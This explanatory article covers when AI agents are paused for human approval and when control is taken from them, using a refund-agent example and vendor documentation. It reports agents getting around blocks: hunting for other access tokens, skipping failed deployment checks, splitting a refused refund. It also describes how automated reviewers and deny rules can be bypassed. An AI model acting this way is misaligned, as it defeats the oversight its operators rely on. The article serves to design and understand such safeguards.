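# When to pause an AI agent for consent and when to take control away from it

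## What it means to pause an agent or to take control from it

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment service. These steps change people's files, accounts and balances, so those who deploy agents keep ways to interrupt them. They can pause the agent until a person agrees to its next action, or take control away from it so that a person or a fixed procedure carries on with the task. The agent halts in both cases, but after a pause it still works out what to do next, whereas after a takeover the person or procedure does.

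An agent works in a cycle. The model proposes an action, usually as a short piece of text that names a tool and the values to give it. Ordinary software around the model either executes the action or rejects it. The result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. Suppose a retailer sets an agent to clean up its customer records and issue any refunds it owes. The agent proposes a search for duplicate accounts, and the database returns two entries for a J. Moreno. The agent proposes merging them. The merged record shows that Moreno paid twice for one order, so the agent proposes a refund of $140. The agent may repeat this cycle hundreds of times in an afternoon. An interruption can prevent a bad refund only if it comes between proposal and execution, a gap that normally lasts a fraction of a second.

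An agent's authority is what its owner permits it to do and what its credentials enable it to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes agency, which depends on the tools an agent can reach, from autonomy, the extent to which its designers let it operate without user involvement. A program that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy. The refund agent has a lot of agency and little autonomy if it can move money but must ask before every payment.

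### Four powers in one refund

Authority over even a single refund divides into four powers. Proposing means choosing the customer, the amount, and the evidence to show any reviewer. Authorizing means deciding that the refund may go ahead. Executing means sending the instruction to the payment service with working credentials. The fourth power, deciding when work resumes, is easy to overlook because it matters only after work has stopped.

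It is often unclear what a user has authorized. A manager who types "clean up the customer records" has authorized some changes, but probably not the deletion of 4,000 dormant accounts. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes a similar case, adapted from its internal incident log, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else. The refund agent could make the same mistake with two J. Morenos in the database.

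Proposing options also gives an agent more power than the word suggests. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, observe that whoever gathers the options can filter them, and that if the person choosing has no other way to learn about them, it is unclear who holds the power. An employee who approves the Moreno merge sees only the two records that the agent has set side by side. The agent's search may have missed a third J. Moreno, a different person at the same address.

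### From a notice to a full stop

The interventions open to the retailer distribute these powers differently.

| Intervention | Who proposes | Who authorizes | Who executes | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice after the fact | Agent | Agent | Agent | Nobody needs to; work never stops |
| Veto window | Agent | Person, by objecting or staying silent | Agent, once the time is up | The clock, unless a person objects |
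| Approval prompt | Agent | Person | Agent, after a yes | Person, by answering |
| Refusal of one action | Agent | Person, who has said no | Agent, for other actions | Agent, at once |
| Narrowed permissions | Agent | Agent within the new limits | Agent within the new limits | Agent |
| Handoff | Successor | Successor | Successor | Successor, through a hand-back |
| Full stop | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Whoever restarts the agent |

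A notice after the fact might be a five o'clock email listing the day's 212 refunds. It helps only if someone can still undo the action. The retailer can restore a merged record from a backup, but it may have to ask customers to send money back. With a veto window, each refund goes out after, say, thirty minutes unless an employee stops it. Silence counts as consent, so the refund goes out even if the employee never saw it. An approval prompt instead holds the refund until someone answers.

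When the employee refuses one refund, the agent keeps its role and moves on to its next task. Narrowing the agent's permissions has a broader effect because it also restricts future actions. The finance department might cap refunds at $100, or revoke the agent's payment credential but let it keep merging records.

In a handoff, the agent may no longer act on the task, and a named person or program becomes responsible for it. This could be an accounts clerk or a fallback procedure, such as a script that reverses unfinished merges and freezes the refund queue. The retailer also has to revoke the agent's credentials, or the clerk and the agent may both pay Moreno. A later hand-back returns the task to the agent. A full stop removes the same powers but appoints no successor, so the unpaid refunds stay in the queue. Feng and colleagues list what should happen after someone presses an agent's off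 switch as an open question.

### Judging a proposal, or deciding what to do

During a pause, the agent still proposes what to do and a person judges the proposal, whereas a handoff makes someone else responsible for deciding what to do next.

Approving an agent's action and taking over its task require different knowledge. To approve the Moreno refund, an employee needs the order, the two payments and the company's refund policy, and can ignore the other 211 cases. A clerk who takes over the task has no proposal to judge, and must find out which merges the agent finished and which refunds the payment service has accepted but not yet settled, then make a plan. A pause is useful only while the agent can still be expected to make reasonable proposals. If it has wrongly concluded that everyone at one address is the same customer, the next fifty prompts will all result from that error, and an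 employee who answers them one at a time may catch some of the mistakes but miss their cause.

Two awkward cases put this distinction under strain. In one, nobody answers the prompt. The agent asks on Friday evening for permission to merge two accounts, and the office is empty until Monday. The agent cannot execute the merge, so one might say that the company has taken control. But nobody at the company has started deciding anything. This is still a pause, and the power to resume work rests with someone who does not know that the question exists. What it turns into depends on the rule for silence:

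- If silence means yes, the prompt was really a veto window.
- If silence means no, the agent receives a refusal and moves on to other records.
- If the question passes to a second employee, the pause continues.
- If the software shuts the agent down, the result is a full stop.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, design guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends a defined time window for reviewers and an escalation path for when they are unavailable. The software around Anthropic's coding agent terminates the agent's process when too many of its actions have been blocked and it has no interface for asking anyone. Either arrangement is a handoff only if the rule assigns someone to take over the task as well as to answer the agent's question.

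The other awkward case is an agent that meets a refusal and tries another route. Suppose an employee turns down a $600 refund, and the agent then proposes two $300 refunds or a $600 store credit. Formally, these are new actions that the employee hasn't refused. Some retries are welcome, such as a proposal that the customer return the goods first. A sensible test is whether the new action would have the effect that the employee refused. Anthropic describes two agents that similarly tried to get around a block, though no person had refused them anything. One hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens, and the other repeated a failed software deployment with an option that skipped the failed check.

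When Anthropic's automated reviewer blocks an action, it returns the denial to the agent with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. The agent can still propose anything after that, and only narrower permissions would make a workaround impossible. After repeated denials, the software stops the model and calls in a person. If the agent handles refunds, that person has to decide whether it should keep proposing them, as well as what to do about the latest one. The episode was a long pause if the agent continues, and a handoff if the employee takes over the refund queue.

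### Where such scales come from

Scales of this kind go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their manipulators. Fully autonomous machines for such work were not available, and the two engineers wanted some of the benefits of autonomy without them. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the levels also answered the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

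Most readers know the levels as a list of ten, which later writers condensed from a three-page table. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. Three levels in between match interventions on the refund agent. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. Johnson and colleagues recount that the original table also split each level into functions, including selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. The first three closely resemble proposing, authorizing and executing.

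The table had no function for stopping, although level 6 includes informing the person in plenty of time to stop the action. The scale also has no obvious place for a handoff, because its title limits it to "a single elemental decisive step" and a handoff concerns everything that remains of the task. Johnson and colleagues also object that numbered levels suggest a steady increase in one quantity when the functions differ in kind. The objection applies equally to the seven interventions above. For example, an agent that may refund up to $5 without asking could have less real power than one that must ask about every refund and always gets approval. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

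Feng and colleagues base their scale on five user roles. They hold the model and its tools constant across the roles because they regard autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. As an operator, the retailer's employee plans the clean-up and asks the agent for help with particular steps. As a collaborator, the employee shares the work and can take over the agent's part at any moment. A consultant gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may have no direct way to take control. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

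On Feng and colleagues' scale of autonomy, an agent whose user is a collaborator must allow control to pass in both directions, and an agent whose user is an approver, two levels higher, must get approval for consequential actions. So as an agent's autonomy rises, users can lose the means to take over its work even though they can still reject its actions. For example, an employee who approves an agent's refunds may have no screen for completing a refund without it.

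Approval may also protect less than it appears to. Several AI companies' safety frameworks treat an agent as risky if it can complete certain tasks by itself, such as earning its own revenue. By that test, a fully autonomous agent that succeeds looks more dangerous than an approval-seeking agent that fails alone. But Feng and colleagues argue that the two pose similar risks if a user could get the second agent past its obstacle with "a simple approval". This is a thought experiment without data, and it depends heavily on the approval being simple. An employee who checks the order history and turns down bad refunds does lower the risk. Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep approvers engaged. They also leave open how to detect a misaligned agent, whose aims are contrary to its user's, when it gradually talks a disengaged user into approving risky actions.

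### What the person needs

Confirmation fatigue is the decline in attention when someone answers many similar approval prompts. AWS warns that sending every agent action to a reviewer leads to rubber-stamping. Claude Code users approve 97% of its prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, though, so the figure alone doesn't show whether users are inattentive or have good reason to approve.

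A handoff depends more heavily on situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* illustrates the three parts with a pilot who reads altitude and heading, a plant operator who combines separate cues into a picture of what is going on, and a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts. Each part depends on the one before. The clerk must see which accounts the agent merged to recognize that it has been treating households as single customers, and must recognize that to foresee that tonight's billing run will charge the wrong people. Training slides from SA Technologies, human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's firm, attribute the loss of this awareness under automation to complacency, altered feedback and the shift from active to passive processing of information. Answering prompts is unlikely to make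 up for this loss, because each prompt shows only one action.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants, explains why good automation leaves its operator poorly prepared to intervene. Skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent months watching a machine may now be an inexperienced operator, and operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the work is harder than normal. They also need time to learn the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, whereas someone who must act quickly after an automatic system fails has only minimal information. Forcing people to keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The systems that fail least often may therefore need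 the greatest investment in operator training. A review some thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

Bainbridge wrote that where shutting down is simple and causes little disruption, the system should do it automatically, and no operator has to catch up with anything. An aircraft in flight can't just shut down, because somebody or something must stabilize it. The refund agent can be in either position within the same minute. Stopping it between two customers disrupts almost nothing, but stopping it halfway through a merge may leave Moreno with an order history in one account and a refund in the other.

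## How current systems pause an agent and how they transfer control

The software around an agent determines whether a stop falls between two customers or halfway through a merge. Most public knowledge of that software comes from product manuals, engineering posts and, in one case, a draft protocol. These documents describe what a system is supposed to do. They can establish who holds which power at which moment, but not how often consent prompts fail to appear or whether people read them before answering.

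### An approval prompt from start to finish

Suppose the refund agent proposes to pay J. Moreno $140 and the retailer requires an employee's approval. The software has to intercept the payment instruction, check it against the rules, save the agent's state, show the employee the request, and collect an answer or stop waiting for one. If the employee approves, the software should confirm that nothing relevant has changed, then issue the refund and log it.

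Interception means catching the tool call before it reaches the payment service. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, does this with a function that runs before every tool execution, according to its *Interventions* documentation. Catching every call is harder when one call contains others. In Claude Code's Code Mode, the agent writes a program that makes several tool calls. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the automated reviewer checks that program once before it runs, but not each call inside it.

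Next, the software checks the call against rules to decide whether a person needs to review it. AWS recommends fixed logic for this step because hostile text could cause an AI model to rate a dangerous request as low-risk. The rules can combine the type of action and the resource it affects with signals such as the time of day or a burst of similar requests. As a baseline, AWS lets agents read data freely, asks for one reviewer on minor changes, and sets stricter conditions, such as a second reviewer or confirmation through a separate channel, for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

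A reviewer may take hours to answer, so the software has to save the agent's state. Keeping the program waiting can fail. On AWS's AgentCore service, for example, the session ends if the wait blocks the agent's health check for 15 minutes. AWS's workflow service, Step Functions, instead pauses the workflow and issues a token. An approval application later returns the token with the reviewer's decision, and the workflow continues from where it stopped.

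Approval prompts vary in how much they show the employee. The ready-made prompt in Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* shows the tool's name and input, followed by "y/n". AWS considers it a design mistake to show only the proposed action. It recommends also giving reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences, with the key factors at the top. In the Moreno case, the employee would see the order, both payments and the fact that the database holds two customers with that name.

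OpenAI added a stronger proof of identity when it let its personal agents, called dots, make purchases. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Each purchase has its own check (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). The scan shows that the right person is holding the phone, but that person may not have read the list of items.

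When no reviewer answers in time, AWS's usual default is to block the operation. Claude Code puts a two-minute limit on some prompts about deleting critical locations, such as the user's home directory, when it is running with few other prompts. Pressing any key stops the countdown. If time runs out, Claude Code denies the deletion and tells the agent what to do instead, so an unattended session keeps working. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further deletions of this kind without asking until the user sends a new message.

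The check between approval and execution is easy to leave out. Suppose the agent asked for the Moreno refund on Friday, a colleague paid it by hand on Saturday, and an employee approves the request on Monday. The approval was reasonable given Friday's facts, but executing the refund would pay Moreno twice. Before executing the approved call, the software should compare it with the one the employee saw, then look up the payment again. AWS lists seven implementation steps for human approval, and none is a check of this kind.

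Claude Code partly guards against changes made after an automated review begins. It can deny an action if another program has altered the action's input since the reviewer saw it. If the user changes the permission mode during a review, Claude Code discards any verdict that the new mode would not have requested.

The system should execute an approved action exactly once. If the connection drops after the payment service has accepted the refund, a retry could send another $140, so the instruction needs an identifier that lets the service recognize a duplicate. The log should then record who approved what. AWS asks for the log to include the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation, the decision and any escalation.

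### What "always allow" gives away

An employee who approves the Moreno refund has checked one payment against one order. If the agent then changes the amount, the customer or the destination account, nobody has checked the new refund. An approval therefore has to specify the tool and every value passed to it, and it should expire after one use.

Claude Code's automated reviewer applies a similar standard to permission that a user types in conversation. To authorize a force-push, which overwrites a software project's shared history, the user has to name the branch; "You can force-push" is not enough. The permission covers one push unless the user says it is a standing permission.

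An employee who presses "always allow" while looking at a $140 refund may also be approving a $9,000 refund next month to an account that nobody has examined. AWS observes that a person who makes such a grant exercises judgment once, when granting it, instead of before each action. It advises against any grant that covers a whole type of operation without limits. It recommends tying every grant to a specific command, resource or pattern of values, making riskier operations ineligible or asking again at intervals, and keeping grants easy to revoke. The retailer might allow refunds under $20 to the original card when the payment service confirms a duplicate charge.

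Permission to run Python scripts is broader than it looks, because a script can do almost anything the user's account can do. Claude Code suspends permissions like this when a session enters auto mode, in which the automated reviewer takes the user's place. Otherwise, the commands that could do the most damage would run without review. Permission to run a project's tests still applies.

Approving one action can also allow an agent to take many others. In Claude Code, a prompt about one shell command may include an option that approves the command and switches the whole session to auto mode. Logins have a similar effect. Since December 2, 2026, ChatGPT dots have been able to sign in to websites with a user's saved passwords. Once the user approves a login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in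 to websites for you* (2026).

### Why an instruction to ask first is not a lock

The retailer could also write "ask before issuing any refund" in the agent's instructions, which would make the model more likely to ask. But a rule in the surrounding software acts on the tool call itself, so it applies even when the model misreads the instruction or follows a contrary one hidden in a web page. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* explains that its confirmation feature exists because an agent may follow instructions contained in retrieved data.

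Claude Code's plan mode shows the difference between instructing an agent not to make edits and blocking them. The agent has an instruction to research and propose changes without making them, and the software normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. But in terminal sessions where the user has made available a mode that skips permission checks, the software does not enforce that block, so if the agent attempts an edit despite the instruction, the edit goes through.

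When a user states a boundary in conversation, such as "don't push", the automated reviewer, which is separate from the agent, blocks actions that would violate it. But the reviewer finds the boundary by rereading the conversation. The software may drop the user's statement when it shortens a long conversation to save space, and the reviewer then stops enforcing the boundary. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

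Deny rules match commands as written, and Anthropic acknowledges that in Code Mode the agent can run commands in forms the rules do not match. Withholding a credential prevents this, because an agent without the payment key cannot issue a refund through the payment service however it phrases the call. Instructions are still useful in situations that nobody can write a rule for, such as when a customer seems confused about what they bought.

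### Claude Code's modes and its automated reviewer

Claude Code's permission modes divide the power to authorize between the user, fixed rules and a second AI model.

| Mode | What runs without review | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files, read-only commands | The user gets a prompt |
| Accept edits | Also edits and common file commands, including deletion, in the working directory | The user gets a prompt |
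| Plan | Reading and research | The automated reviewer or the user checks commands; edits wait for approval of the plan |
| Auto | Reading files and most edits in the working directory | The automated reviewer allows or blocks them |
| Don't ask | Reading files and actions approved in advance | The software denies them |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few actions, such as deleting the home directory, still lead to a prompt or a denial |

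Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. It checks each action in a fixed order. The user's rules come first and can allow an action, deny it or require a prompt. The software then approves most reads and edits in the working directory, on the reasoning that developers can inspect and reverse such edits with version control. The remaining actions, mainly shell commands and network operations, go to the automated reviewer.

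Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages. First, a fast filter gives a single yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking. The model reasons through an action only if the filter flags it, mainly to allow harmless actions that the filter would have blocked. In Anthropic's tests, some dangerous actions still got through.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or most of its tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. As a result, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent got a job number from a database query or made it up. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

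When one agent delegates work to another, a reviewer can mistake the first agent's instructions for a request from the user. Claude Code therefore checks the task before the second agent starts, checks each of its actions, and reviews its work at the end. If this last review finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the second agent's report, because the actions have already happened.

Auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total in a session. Users cannot change these limits. The pause is not a handoff, and it may be brief, because auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the prompted action. A user who approves quickly may never learn why the reviewer blocked the earlier actions. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the company's systems, but they could also come from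 an agent pursuing the wrong goal.

In Anthropic's earlier account, a run without a user interface ended when it reached this limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working.

### Approval features for developers

Companies often build their agents from ready-made components, whose names can be misleading. Strands Agents, for example, offers five types of intervention. "Proceed" lets an operation continue, and "deny" blocks it. "Guide" cancels a tool call and gives the model feedback so it can try again. "Confirm" pauses for a person's confirmation. "Transform" changes the content before the operation continues, for example by removing a social security number from an email.

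For the refund agent, a developer might deny any refund to an account outside the company's records, guide the agent to add a missing order number, and ask an employee to confirm refunds above $100. The order matters because each check receives the content as changed by earlier ones. A transform should come before the confirm if the employee is to approve the final text.

Some settings matter more than the type of intervention. If a check crashes, Strands can end the run, ignore the failure or treat it as a denial. It ends the run by default, but Strands recommends denial for security checks. A developer can also supply the answer to a "confirm" in advance, in which case the agent never pauses, so a confirmation step in the code doesn't prove that a person answers it. When a check sends the model's response back with guidance, Strands doesn't limit the number of retries, so the developer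 has to add a limit. None of the five intervention types appoints anyone to take over the task.

Developers using Amazon's Bedrock Agents service can choose between "user confirmation" and "return of control". AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* compares the two using an agent that books time off. With user confirmation, the employee sees the request for three days off and confirms or rejects it, and the agent then executes or drops it. With return of control, the employee gets a form and can correct a start date that falls on a Sunday, and the company's application, rather than the agent, submits the request.

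Return of control therefore gives the person more power over one action, but the agent keeps the task. AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information* describes how the application sends the result back under the same identifier and the agent uses it to choose its next step. In AWS's example, an agent suggesting activities for a day in Seattle needs the weather. The application has control only while it looks up the forecast. It reports rain, and the agent recommends something indoors.

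When the application executes an action instead of the agent, it also becomes responsible for checking it. Suppose the agent confirms that an employee has five days of leave and presents a form requesting three, but the employee changes the three to a hundred. The agent's check no longer applies, and only the application can catch the error. The application also has to tell the agent what it submitted, or the agent may continue with the old dates.

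Amazon closed this version of the service to new customers on July 30, 2026, but existing agents still run. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode* names inline functions in its AgentCore service as the replacement for return of control. Inline functions work the same way but have a less misleading name. The agent calls one and pauses while the customer's own code decides what to do and sends back a result.

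### A handoff from start to finish

Suppose the retailer discovers that the refund agent has been merging the records of everyone who shares an address, and wants a clerk to take over. A complete handoff has seven steps.

1. Block new actions. The software that intercepts tool calls refuses everything from this agent, from any agents working under it and from jobs that it has scheduled. The model may go on producing proposals, but they have no effect.

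2. Revoke the agent's credentials. The block covers only calls that pass through the intercepting software, and a script that the agent left running may hold its own copy of the payment key. Revocation has to include open login sessions, which can outlast a change of password.

3. Finish or undo the actions in progress. A half-completed merge can go either way. If the payment service has already accepted a refund, the retailer may have to let it settle and correct the accounts afterwards. This work needs valid credentials, which should belong to the clerk or to a fallback procedure and not to the agent.

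4. Record what the agent did and what remains. The agent's own summary is a poor basis for this, because an agent that mistakes households for individuals will list its bad merges as finished work. The clerk needs the database's change history and the payment service's records.

5. Name the recipient. "The finance team" is too vague if each of its members can assume that another has taken the case.

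6. Get the recipient's acceptance. A message in an inbox transfers nothing until someone accepts the task. In the meantime the block should stay in place, with a fallback procedure holding the queue if customers cannot wait.

7. Set the conditions for hand-back. The retailer might require a corrected matching rule, a successful test on known households and a manager's decision. The agent then needs an up-to-date record of the accounts, because the clerk will have changed many of them.

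The first two steps depend on each other. If the retailer revokes the credentials while the agent is still issuing new actions, some of those actions may fail halfway. If the retailer only blocks the agent, the agent can still act through any route that bypasses the intercepting software.

### A browser takeover and a proposed handoff message

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI once offered, operated a web browser on a remote machine. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes how the agent paused at a login page and asked the user to take over the browser. The system captured no screenshots while the user typed a password. The user then returned control, and the agent tried to continue from where it had stopped.

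That privacy protection made it harder to hand control back to the agent, which could see the page as the user had left it but had no screenshots of what the user had done while in control. OpenAI acknowledged that if the agent could not resume, it might need to re-establish the run or prompt the user again.

The cloud browser, which succeeded the discontinued ChatGPT agent, launched without support for logins or payments. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a task stopped if a website required either, and the user might have to complete the last step alone. OpenAI added support for logins in August 2026. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reports that the cloud browser now stops at a login page and shows a secure form where the user enters the password. Before the form appears, a separate AI model checks where the data is going and whether the page looks like phishing.

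Dots go a step further, since the user approves a saved login and types nothing. OpenAI has thus moved from having users take over the whole browser to log in, to having them fill in a form, to asking only for their approval. This saves users some effort and may expose fewer passwords to fake websites. But users no longer operate the site even briefly, so they have less chance to notice that the agent has put the wrong goods in the basket.

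*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) is a draft standard for the messages that people and agents exchange when they share work. It covers cases where an agent declines to make a decision or one participant passes a task to another, which many systems leave to chat messages.

An agent that declines sends an abstention with a category, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a decision beyond its authority. The coordinator, a program that routes and records the messages, then escalates the case to a suitable person or group. Without the category, an agent that stopped for a good reason would look the same as one that crashed or timed out. If the refund agent can't tell the two J. Morenos apart, it can report insufficient evidence, and the retailer can later count how often that happens.

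CHAP lets an agent resolve smaller doubts by asking a question with fixed options, a deadline and a default answer. For example, a support agent might ask which of a customer's two orders to cancel. The default deserves as much care as the question, because it applies whenever nobody answers by the deadline.

A CHAP handoff message contains a summary of the task, its current status, the next action, any obstacles and the policies in force. The coordinator reassigns the task only after the recipient accepts. The protocol handles the record, the recipient and the acceptance well, but Shahid and colleagues leave the security of external tools to whoever deploys it. The coordinator could therefore list the clerk as the owner of the refund queue while the agent still held a working payment key.

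CHAP also has commands to pause, resume and roll back work. A rollback adds a correction to the log without erasing earlier entries, but it does not recover money that has already left the account. Two versions of the software, written in different programming languages, pass the same tests, so they can exchange messages correctly. It is not known whether the messages help people take over work, and Shahid and colleagues list trials across different sectors and the burden on reviewers among the open problems. They also state that the protocol does not prevent people from approving something without reading it.

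### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness, but probably not a refund agent.

Providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, in proportion to the risks. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

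The article's requirement of a safe state is hard for agents to meet. Ending a hiring agent's process after it has rejected half of the applicants stops the software, but leaves some people with a rejection and others with no decision. A provider that takes the requirement seriously would have to plan for actions in progress, much as in the third step of a handoff. The article does not require an approval prompt before every action or specify who should take over after a stop.

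The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026. The duties would apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. If the amendment took effect in that form, Article 14 does not yet bind the provider of a hiring agent.

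## Decision models for asking and for handing over

Product manuals explain how to hold an action or transfer a task, but leave the retailer to decide which refunds should trigger a consent prompt and when a clerk should take over the queue. Decision models address both questions by assigning each option a value that accounts for the employee's time, the chance of a bad refund and the harm from delay.

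### What a pause takes for granted

An approval prompt protects the retailer only if someone or something can recognize a dangerous action before it runs, the agent's proposals are still worth judging, the reviewer can judge them, and waiting is safe. When one of these conditions fails, another intervention usually works better.

Recognizing dangerous actions beforehand requires sorting actions into categories. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system built for close work with a user, in which a model checks whether each action is irreversible, harmful or impactful. Sending an email or making a purchase needs approval, an ordinary web search does not, and doubtful cases go to the user. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are a burden to maintain. Reviewers may also disagree about which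 category an action belongs in. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model label 125 coding-agent actions in the roles of three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. Because the reviewers were simulated, these numbers are weak evidence of how far real employees would differ.

Some harm can't be seen in any single action. If the refund agent pays $8 to each of 400 accounts that one fraudster controls, no single refund seems large enough to justify asking for consent, yet the retailer loses $3,200. Narrower permissions help here, because a cap on the day's total limits the loss even if nobody spots the fraud. But a cap doesn't help when the task itself is dangerous. A company that wants an agent to delete 4,000 dormant accounts can't cap the agent at ten deletions. It could instead have the agent hide the accounts and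 erase the data a month later, so that a notice sent after the accounts are hidden still leaves time to restore them.

When one mistake lies behind all the agent's proposals, as with the merged households, a handoff is better than more prompts. But a run of bad proposals may instead mean that the agent is missing one fact, such as a change in the refund policy, which an employee can supply in a sentence. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise existing agents through five tasks each. Participants corrected an error in 33 of the 40 runs, usually by telling the agent how to fix it. In two runs they downloaded the agent's document and repaired it themselves because the errors were minor. So people sometimes take over from an agent whose work is nearly right because finishing it is easier than explaining the fix.

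Reviewers can fail even when they are trying. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the person in a workflow may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work or lack the authority to stop it. In five of Zhou and colleagues' 40 runs, participants failed to identify an error that was present. Two of these runs involved hotel bookings in which it was unclear what counted as wrong. In the other three, from a cooking game, participants saw that the result was wrong but could not find the first mistake. The usual remedy is a more expert reviewer, an automated reviewer or a rule that denies the action, but handing the task to the same puzzled person can also work. For example, a clerk who cannot check a 40-line script for merging accounts may have no trouble merging two accounts by hand.

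Waiting is unsafe if, for example, a thief is emptying a customer's gift card and the agent proposes to freeze it. An employee can easily lift a freeze, so the agent should act at once and send a notice. If the agent is halfway through a merge, a fallback procedure should reverse the merge. The agent can sometimes still ask when a decision is urgent. For example, if it wants to cancel a suspicious order just before the van leaves, it can hold the parcel back and then ask.

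### Horvitz's rule for interrupting a user

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposes a rule for a much smaller risk, an unwanted calendar window. LookOut, a Microsoft prototype, read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

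Let g be the probability that the user wants an appointment. Each option has one value if the user wants one and another if not. Horvitz puts these values on a scale from 0 to 1. The values below are illustrative.

| Option | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Act | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The expected utility of acting is g × 1.00 + (1 − g) × 0.20, and the other two rows work the same way. With these values, LookOut should do nothing if g is below 31%, ask if it is between 31% and 80%, and act if it is above 80%. The system can compare g with these two thresholds for each email instead of repeating the calculation. LookOut also let users set the thresholds themselves.

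The thresholds depend on the user's attention. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work. If that lowers the window's value from 0.20 to 0, LookOut should act without asking only when g exceeds 84%. Horvitz also found that people spent longer on long emails before they were ready for help, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with those emails.

LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, the refund agent could draft a payment for an employee to complete.

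LookOut's problem was easier than the retailer's for two reasons. Its users knew whether they wanted an appointment, so LookOut could rely on their answers, whereas an employee may look at a dangerous refund and approve it. A missing answer also did little harm, because LookOut then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

### When a prompt pays

A rule for approval prompts therefore has to allow for reviewers who miss things. It needs four quantities:

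- p is the chance that the proposed action is dangerous.
- H is the harm if a dangerous action goes ahead.
- q is the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer refuses.
- c is the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time and the delay.

Without a prompt, the expected harm is p × H. With one, the reviewer stops a fraction q of the dangerous actions, so the expected harm falls to p × (1 − q) × H, but the company pays c. The prompt saves p × q × H and is worthwhile if

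p × q × H > c.

Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous, the harm is $5,000, and asking costs $0.40, or about thirty seconds of an employee's time at $48 an hour. The expected harm without review is $5 per action, so asking is worth the cost only if the reviewer catches more than 8% of dangerous actions. A prompt prevents $0.85 of expected harm at a catch rate of 17%, but only $0.25 at 5%. The 17% and 5% rates come from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who caught a smaller share as the prompts accumulated.

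Reviewers also refuse actions that were safe. Let f be the share of safe actions they refuse and L the loss from each such refusal, such as a customer who waits another week for a refund. The condition becomes

p × q × H > c + (1 − p) × f × L.

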